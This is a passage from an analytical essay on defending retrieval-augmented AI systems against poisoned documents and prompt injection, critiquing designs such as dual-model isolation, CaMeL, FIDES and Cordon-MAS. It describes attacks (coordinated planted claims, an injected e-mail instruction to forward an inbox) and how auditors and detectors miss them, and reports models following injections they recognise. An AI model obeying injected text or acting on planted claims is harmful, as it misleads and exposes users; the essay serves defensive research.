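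Warnings to the agents had mixed effects. When Wang and colleagues added descriptions of the current attack strategies to the prompt, average adoption fell from 27% to 17%, but paralysis fell only from 48% to 44%. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on HotpotQA, adoption fell from 24% to 7% while paralysis rose from 65% to 82%, so the warning mostly replaced deception with refusal. On the same questions, by contrast, GLM-5.1's paralysis rate fell from 57% to 13%, and its rate of correct answers rose from 30% to 82%.

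Wang and colleagues consider paralysis less severe than adoption, which seems right for most questions. If a refusal mentions a contradiction, the user also learns that something is wrong, and the operator has a reason to inspect the documents. But a refusal can be dangerous when the user needs the suppressed information, for instance after an overdose. An answer that describes the conflict and recommends the standard dose until a doctor advises otherwise would help the attacker much less than a refusal.

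### When ignoring a flag is reasonable

Yu and colleagues conclude in *Detecting Is Not Resolving* that developers should make it a main design goal to tie what a model does to what it notices. One could object that a model with unreliable flags is sometimes right to ignore them.

Axelsson's security officer is in this position. Research on power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm system when half of its alarms are false. In the 1999 paper, Axelsson wrote that frequent false alarms would teach the officer to "safely ignore" all alarms, then changed this to "(un)safely ignore" in the 2000 version. Both descriptions fit, because if 2% of alarms are real, the officer is right to dismiss 98 out of 100, but the other two are the intrusions the system was installed to catch. Axelsson also repeats the old security advice that attackers should try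 to get past a building's alarm during working hours, because staff who are used to false alarms are less likely to react if it goes off.

A language model might have learned a similar habit, because most disagreements between texts are innocent. In the sample that Cattan and colleagues examined, misinformation accounted for only about 2% of disagreements. At that rate, a model that treated every disagreement as an attack would nearly always be wrong.

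The strength of this defence depends on what would be lost by acting on a false alarm. In the vitamin D question, a user who kept to the standard dose would lose little even if the warning about kidney damage were mistaken. The defence is weaker still for injected instructions, since an assistant can usually finish its task without obeying a suspicious command on a web page. Claude Sonnet 5 follows a fifth of the injections it can recognise, and it's hard to see a good reason for that. The defence is most plausible for ordinary factual questions, where discarding a source can mean losing the right answer.

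An experiment could test whether a model has good reason to disregard its own flags. The model would answer the same questions using clean and poisoned sets of documents, and some of the clean sets would contain innocent conflicts. Researchers would record every flag and whether the model acted on it. If the model disregarded 90% of its false flags but only 20% of its true ones, it would be using other evidence to tell them apart, and forcing it to act on every flag would make its answers worse. If it disregarded 80% of both, it might be doing so because its flags are too unreliable to act on, or the flags might have little influence on its answers for some other reason.

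Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the base rate and the stakes. An officer who learned that half of all alarms were now real would start investigating them, and would take more care over the payroll server than over a spare printer. A model with reasonable habits should likewise act on more of its flags when it learns that half of a collection is planted, and when a question concerns a drug dose rather than a film. If neither change made a difference, the model would not be ignoring its flags for the officer's reasons.

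Existing experiments can't settle this. The vitamin D conversations always included planted text, so they don't show how the models treat false flags. *BrowseSafe++* has a clean copy of every attacked page, but Chen and colleagues had the models carry out tasks only on the attacked pages.

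## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes the answer

A system that removes documents or withholds answers after an alarm works only as well as its detector. A reference monitor does not depend on a detector. Its closest equivalent in retrieval is isolation, in which software prevents the model that writes the answer from reading the untrusted text. If the remedy for the monitoring-control gap is enforcement outside the model, isolation is the most thorough form of that enforcement.

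Isolation gives strong protection against injected instructions but less against false claims, because the answer has to use some claims from the documents, and the system has to select which ones.

### Integrity levels and information flow

A list of permissions controls which programs may change a file, but it does not stop a trusted program from filling the file with something it read elsewhere. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by K. J. Biba for the US Air Force, dealt with this problem. It lists supplying false data as one way to sabotage a program, and compares indirect sabotage to poison hidden in food.

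Biba gave every program s and every file o an integrity level, written il(s) and il(o). Under the strict version of the policy,

s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)

s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

A program therefore can't take in data less trustworthy than itself, or write to anything more trustworthy. Biba proved that under these rules information can't move from a lower level to a higher one, however many programs and files it passes through. The report also considers looser policies, which would treat a RAG system quite differently:

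| Policy | When the answering model tries to read an untrusted web page |
|---|---|
| **Strict integrity** | The software refuses. |
| **Low-water mark** | The model may read the page, but its own level drops to that of the page, so it can no longer modify anything more trusted. |
| **Ring** | The model may read the page, and is responsible for validating it. |
| **Low-water mark audit** | The model may read the page, and the software records how untrustworthy the answer's sources could have been. |

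An ordinary RAG system whose prompt tells the model to check its documents is close to the ring policy. Biba accepted that this policy gives weaker assurance and relied on verifying that the program handles bad data properly, but nobody can yet verify a language model in that way.

Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), worked out how labels should combine, eleven years before publishing the intrusion-detection model. Information flows from a to b, on this account, whenever it affects the value of b. If a program computes a result from several inputs, then

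class of f(a₁, …, aₙ) = class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ)

where ⊕ picks the lowest class that information from all the inputs may enter. The classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have exactly one such lowest class.

Denning was mainly concerned with secrecy, but the rule works for integrity too. With two classes, trusted data may flow into an untrusted file but not the reverse, so anything that combines trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. An answer based on nine pages of a clinic's official guidelines and one page of an open wiki is therefore untrusted.

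Data can also influence an output without being copied into it. Suppose b starts with a nonzero value and a program runs the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0". Anyone who later finds b unchanged learns that a was not 0, although the program never assigned anything to b. Denning calls this an implicit flow. A planted document that makes a RAG system refuse to answer influences the output in the same way, even if none of the document's words appear in it.

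If followed strictly, these rules would prevent a system from ever giving a trusted answer based on the open web. Practical systems therefore allow endorsement, which here means deliberately marking untrusted data as trusted after some check, not a model's endorsement of a false claim. Endorsement is safe only if the check establishes whatever the next program relies on. Software can check that text is a valid date if the program needs a date, but if it needs a true statement about vitamin D, the check has to establish that the statement is true.

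Integrity also requires more trust in programs than secrecy does. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, points out that a program can't leak a secret it has never read, but can introduce bad data without reading any. Similarly, a language model can make up a figure for a safe dose even when it is isolated from untrusted text.

### Designs that stop injected instructions

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed a dual-model pattern for assistants that handle e-mail and other outside text. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads the outside text. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes results between them under placeholder names, so the privileged model can refer to a result without reading it.

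Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the latest e-mail about vitamin D and send the summary to Ann. The privileged model plans to fetch the e-mail, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the contents of SUMMARY to Ann. If the e-mail contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may write a strange summary as a result. But it cannot send anything, and the privileged model never reads the instruction.

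The pattern has a weakness when an action depends on untrusted data, for example if the user wants the summary sent to an address given in the e-mail. CaMeL (2025) builds on the same division of labour. *InceptionRAG* (2026) summarises it as a protected model that plans the logic and a restricted model that extracts information. CaMeL's software also tracks where each value came from and checks this against a policy before running a tool, so it can block mail to an address that came from an untrusted message.

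FIDES (2025), from researchers at Microsoft, attaches integrity and secrecy labels to the data an agent handles and combines them much as Denning proposed. Under a plain low-water mark rule, an agent that read one untrusted page could be barred from sensitive actions for the rest of its task. FIDES reduces this problem by replacing untrusted results with placeholders in the planning model's context, so the context stays trusted.

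*Formal Guide to AIOracles* (2026) argues that proposals like these for controlling agents' access are hard to compare because they share no formal foundation, and tries to provide one.

All these designs exploit the fact that an assistant can usually choose its actions without reading the untrusted text. They offer no comparable protection against a false claim. If the e-mail states that 10,000 IU a day is harmless, the quarantined model will probably include that in the summary, and the assistant will send the summary to Ann as planned, misinforming her without breaking any rule.

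### How Cordon-MAS handles a question

Cordon-MAS tries to extend isolation to false claims. Yu and colleagues base it on what they call the Cordon Principle, which forbids any agent that writes the final answer from reading untrusted evidence in natural language. The system divides the work among four agents, all running on the same language model in the main tests:

| Agent | What it reads | What it produces |
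|---|---|---|
| **Extractor** | The question and the retrieved documents | Claim cards, each with one factual assertion and its source |
| **Auditor** | Claim cards | A decision to certify or reject each claim |
| **Gate** | The question and the certified claims | A verdict that the evidence is sufficient, insufficient or conflicting |
| **Synthesizer** | The question and the certified claims | The answer, if the gate allows one |

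For the vitamin D question, the extractor might reduce the planted sentence to a card with the entity "10,000 IU of vitamin D a day", the relation "carries" and the object "no toxicity risk". Any invented authorities and persuasive language should be left out, and so should any command, since the card has no place for one.

The published prompts include an instruction for the extractor to copy assertions verbatim where possible, and each card has a field for the text of the claim. The synthesizer may therefore still read the attacker's own words, one assertion at a time, and the argument that a model can't read text without being influenced applies to those words too. In Denning's terms, information still flows from the document to the answer. The auditor's certificate raises a claim to trusted status, so the protection depends on how good the audit is.

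### The risk score

The auditor uses two quantities. Support, S, is the share of claims about the same entity from other documents that agree with the claim. Influence, I, is how much the answer changes if the system leaves the claim out. The risk score is

R = I × (1 − S)

The auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65 and certifies those at or below 0.45. It treats scores in between as uncertain and withholds those claims as well. Some invented values show how this works:

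| Claim | Influence | Support | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted claim with little support from other documents | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Rejected |
| Accurate claim that most documents support | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Certified |
| Accurate correction of a common error | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | Rejected |
| One of several planted claims that agree | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | Certified |

The formula gives a high score to an isolated claim that would change the answer, which could come from a lone planted document or from a lone page that corrects a common error. When several planted documents make the same claim, the score falls because support rises and influence drops. Influence drops because leaving out one copy changes little while the others remain.

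The test for agreement can also miss honest support. It counts two claims as agreeing only if more than half of the distinct words across their two objects appear in both. "Kidney damage" and "damage to kidneys" share one word out of four, so two documents giving the same warning in these words would not count as supporting each other.

It's also unclear how closely the auditor follows the formula. Its prompt has instructions to estimate support, look for suspicious patterns and give a verdict of high risk, uncertain or low risk, but doesn't mention influence.

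The prompt also lists "clean reference claims" beside the claims to be audited, which raises a more serious question because Yu and colleagues don't explain where the clean claims come from. They state that the system has no labels showing which documents are genuine and no outside knowledge base, and that it relies only on consistency within the collection. If the software took the clean claims from the researchers' own records of what they had planted, the auditor had information that no real system would have.

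This could be innocent, since the list might contain claims that had already passed the audit, or the field might be left over from an earlier version. In one later run the auditor certified nearly all the planted claims, which would be surprising if it had a reliable list of true ones. But the published prompt doesn't fit the stated assumptions, which makes the low attack success rates harder to trust.

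### Results and costs

Yu and colleagues used five sets of 43–50 questions. Attacks succeeded on an average of 27.5% of questions with no defence and 2.1% (5 of 241) with Cordon-MAS.

The best of the other defences was RobustRAG, at 14.3%. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes RobustRAG as processing each retrieved document separately and then combining the responses, which limits the influence of any one document. The method relies on genuine passages outnumbering planted ones. Sample answers refer to "both groups", so the version in this comparison seems to have split the documents into only two groups. One planted document could then affect half of the responses, so the comparison may understate RobustRAG's effectiveness.

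The ablation study, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, gives different figures for the complete Cordon-MAS. The system averages 4.8% with the random seed used for the main results. With a second seed, it averages 6.8% in the ablation study but 0.8% in the main results. Any of these would be a large improvement on 27.5%, but they can't all describe the same runs.

Much of the protection came from refusing to answer. Cordon-MAS declined 40% of clean questions on average, while the gate blocked 67% of the poisoned questions that reached it. On SciFact, the set of scientific claims, the figures were 26% and 86%. An attacker who only wanted to suppress an answer would often have succeeded.

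An attack success rate doesn't show this kind of damage. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose comparing responses to the same questions under clean and poisoned conditions, each with and without the defence. In their tests on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, existing defences prevented some attacks but introduced the attacker's answer in some cases. The ranking of the defences could also change depending on the criterion for success.

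On clean questions, Cordon-MAS answered 60%, and about 82% of those answers were correct, so about 49% of all questions got a correct answer. Yu and colleagues report 53% for the undefended system, though the average in their table is 60%. They measured correctness on only three of the five sets, so comparing the systems on those three is safer. The rows below count refusals as well as answers, and the remaining answers were partly correct.

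| Question set | Correct: undefended / Cordon-MAS | Wrong: undefended / Cordon-MAS | Cordon-MAS declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 46% / 64% | 30% / 3% | 26% |
| Natural Questions | 66% / 39% | 14% / 3% | 50% |
| MS MARCO | 67% / 64% | 12% / 4% | 21% |

Cordon-MAS made wrong answers rare on all three sets, which is a benefit where errors are dangerous. It gave more correct answers than the undefended system on SciFact, even with refusals counted against it, but far fewer on Natural Questions.

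Yu and colleagues also write that the undefended system silently gave wrong answers to 47% of questions, but that figure includes partly correct answers. Averaged over the three sets, 19% were simply wrong.

HotpotQA had the most refusals, at 60% of clean questions. Its questions require combining facts from several documents, but the extractor handles each document separately. Running the four agents also cost 2.8 times as much as plain RAG and took 2.2 times as long.

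### A second sample of questions

On SciFact, attacks against Cordon-MAS succeeded far more often in a larger sample than in the main test. In the main test, one attack in 50 (2%) succeeded. In the new sample of about 100 questions, 46.9% succeeded with the same auditor and 26.5% with an improved one.

This is far too large to be chance. Yu and colleagues attribute it to the new sample, which they say had more planted documents per question and more that agreed with one another. But the undefended system did about equally badly in both samples (62% and 65%). In the first sample, the retriever already returned 238 planted documents for 50 questions, almost five per question, although the description of the attack mentions only one.

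The extractor's output differed much more. It extracted 40 planted claims in the first sample, fewer than one per question, and 568 in the second, nearly six per question. A claim that the extractor misses can't reach the synthesizer or support other planted claims. The 2% may therefore be due in large part to the extractor missing most of what the attacker had planted.

Yu and colleagues warn that missed claims can lower the attack rate "for the wrong reason", though they conclude this was not the main explanation. An extractor improved to help the system answer more clean questions might also pick up more planted claims.

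### A false claim is content

Isolation can remove commands and rhetoric from what the synthesizer reads, but a false claim is part of a document's content, which a retrieval system is designed to use in its answer. Once a planted claim has passed the audit, the synthesizer is likely to repeat it, especially since its prompt forbids it to use its own knowledge.

The ablation study supports this objection. When Yu and colleagues removed the auditor, the synthesizer still read only claim cards, but every extracted claim could now reach it if the gate allowed an answer. Attack success rose from 6% to 41%, which is higher than plain RAG's 27.5% with no defence. It exceeded plain RAG on four of the five question sets.

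Separating the synthesizer from the documents therefore seems to have given no protection by itself, and may have done harm. The synthesizer receives the claim on a card without the surrounding text that might have made it look doubtful, and is told to rely on it. The exact difference is uncertain because the comparison is between two sets of runs, but Cordon-MAS clearly depends on its auditor. The auditor is a detector, and its verdicts can be wrong even though the software enforces them.

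Planted documents that agree with one another are the hardest test for the auditor. In one such attack, 70% of planted claims passed the audit, and the pass rate for the whole pipeline was 63%. The 63% measures certification by the pipeline's checks, not how many final answers endorsed the claims. Yu and colleagues list endorsement rates of 8–10% for this attack, but they calculated them by scaling other results.

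They did judge final answers in a test that planted five documents per question, with false claims presented as corrections of earlier findings. On SciFact, the attack succeeded on 62% of questions with no defence, 60% with the original auditor and 26% with the improved one. On Natural Questions, it succeeded on 10% with no defence and on none with Cordon-MAS. The 60% result is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing rhetoric stops an attack, unless the extractor preserved the rhetoric by copying text verbatim.

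The improved auditor also has the model rate each claim's plausibility from 0 to 1, based on its prior knowledge. If the rating falls below 0.3, a fixed rule assigns a high risk score regardless of how many documents agree. This ties a flag to an outcome, as advocates of enforcement recommend, and it helped. But the improved auditor still certified 35% of the planted claims in the second SciFact sample. The rule also works only where the model has enough prior knowledge to rate a claim as implausible.

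Agreement among documents is ambiguous evidence. The auditor in Cordon-MAS treats it as a sign that a claim is true, while the GuardRAG filter treats unusually close agreement as a sign of an attack. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that genuine documents on the same subject can resemble coordinated poison, and that telling the two apart remains an open problem. Their filter also works less well when only a few planted documents are retrieved, because the pattern it looks for becomes too faint to detect reliably.

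### Evidence the attacker doesn't control

Yu and colleagues reply that documents that agree with each other don't refute the Cordon Principle. If an attacker controls every document the auditor can compare, the auditor can't tell from those documents alone whether their agreement is genuine or coordinated, so the system needs outside information. They suggest giving the auditor provenance, records of each source's authority, or a verified knowledge base, any of which they could add without changing the rest of the design.

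This seems right, and isolation provides a convenient place for such checks, since every claim must pass through one component. But most of the protection would then come from the outside information. A table of maximum doses, for example, would also catch the planted vitamin D claim in an ordinary RAG system.

Biba's levels can express provenance. A clinic could give its official guidelines a high level and its wiki a low one without judging any individual claim. But Biba distinguished integrity from quality. Data with integrity conform to a standard set outside the system, and that standard may be poor.

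Some provenance signals are hard to fake. *ReliabilityRAG*, a defence for web search, uses signals such as a page's search ranking. To plant a convincing page, an attacker must then also get past search engines, whose developers have decades of experience resisting ranking manipulation.

Judging whole documents by their source can waste good evidence, though. *ReliableRAG* compares its own method, which evaluates individual statements, with two others that discount or exclude low-credibility documents. The other two got substantially worse as the share of misinformation rose, while *ReliableRAG* lost little accuracy, possibly because it could still use true statements from unreliable documents.

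Developers could also try to keep planted documents out of the collection. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) concludes that checks made when documents enter a collection can't stop coordinated poisoning at any acceptable false alarm rate. The argument is about the geometry of embeddings, so it applies most clearly to filters that examine where a new document's embedding lies among the others. It may not apply to rules about who can add documents.

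Another option is to look for new evidence instead of weighing the evidence already retrieved. *Socrates-RAG* (2026) treats the possible answers as hypotheses, identifies a premise that one of them needs, and searches for a record that would confirm or refute it. For vitamin D, it might look for the clinical trial that the planted document claims to summarise. In 48 test scenarios, its rate of safe and accurate results was 14.6 percentage points higher than the alternative's. It did better in eight scenarios and worse in one, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The method also needs at least one relevant source that the attacker hasn't reached.

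### Letting a reasoning model read the documents

Isolation may also discard information that a capable model could use. Ghassabi proposed in August 2026 that models capable of deliberate reasoning be allowed to read the raw text.

If the main problem is deciding which source to believe, giving the model that writes the answer less to read seems like the wrong solution. "No toxicity risk" looks the same on a claim card whether it came from a large trial, a study of twelve people or an advertisement. A model with the whole document can detect the difference. It can also follow an argument that runs through several documents, which the extractor in Cordon-MAS can't do.

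Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning lets a model read raw text safely. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reviews earlier work in which false premises cut models' accuracy by 10–72% on questions they could otherwise answer, and explicit instructions to correct the error worked less than half the time. It also cites simulations of social pressure in which reasoning models went along with a mistaken majority only about 3% of the time. This suggests that reasoning models might also resist several planted documents that agree, although other speakers' opinions may be easier to resist than documents that look like evidence.

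Older models without such training did badly when they read false text directly. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 abandoned correct knowledge in about 57% and 56% of cases when all the retrieved text was false, and false text tended to make them more confident in wrong answers. Greater capability didn't help in the undefended tests by Yu and colleagues, where attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 38% of the time with GPT-4o and 4% with DeepSeek-Chat. But these results don't show what a reasoning model of late 2026 would do.

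*TriShieldRAG* (2026) checks documents for provenance and consistency, but its design assumes that some raw planted text will still reach the models that write answers. It therefore has models from several vendors vote, since a text that misleads one may not mislead the others. Nobody has tested TriShieldRAG on the attacks used against Cordon-MAS, or the reverse.

A designer could also combine isolation with careful reading by having a reasoning model read the full documents and return a verdict on each claim in a fixed format. A second model would then write the answer from the accepted claims. The fixed format would keep commands away from the second model, and the first would have the context that claim cards leave out. However, if the first model accepted a false claim, the second would still receive it.

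Researchers could test whether isolation helps against false claims by comparing this design with the same reasoning model reading the documents and answering directly. They should give both systems the same questions with clean and poisoned documents, including planted documents that agree with each other, and count correct answers as well as successful attacks. If the two systems did equally well, the separation would be worth using only where injected instructions are also a danger.
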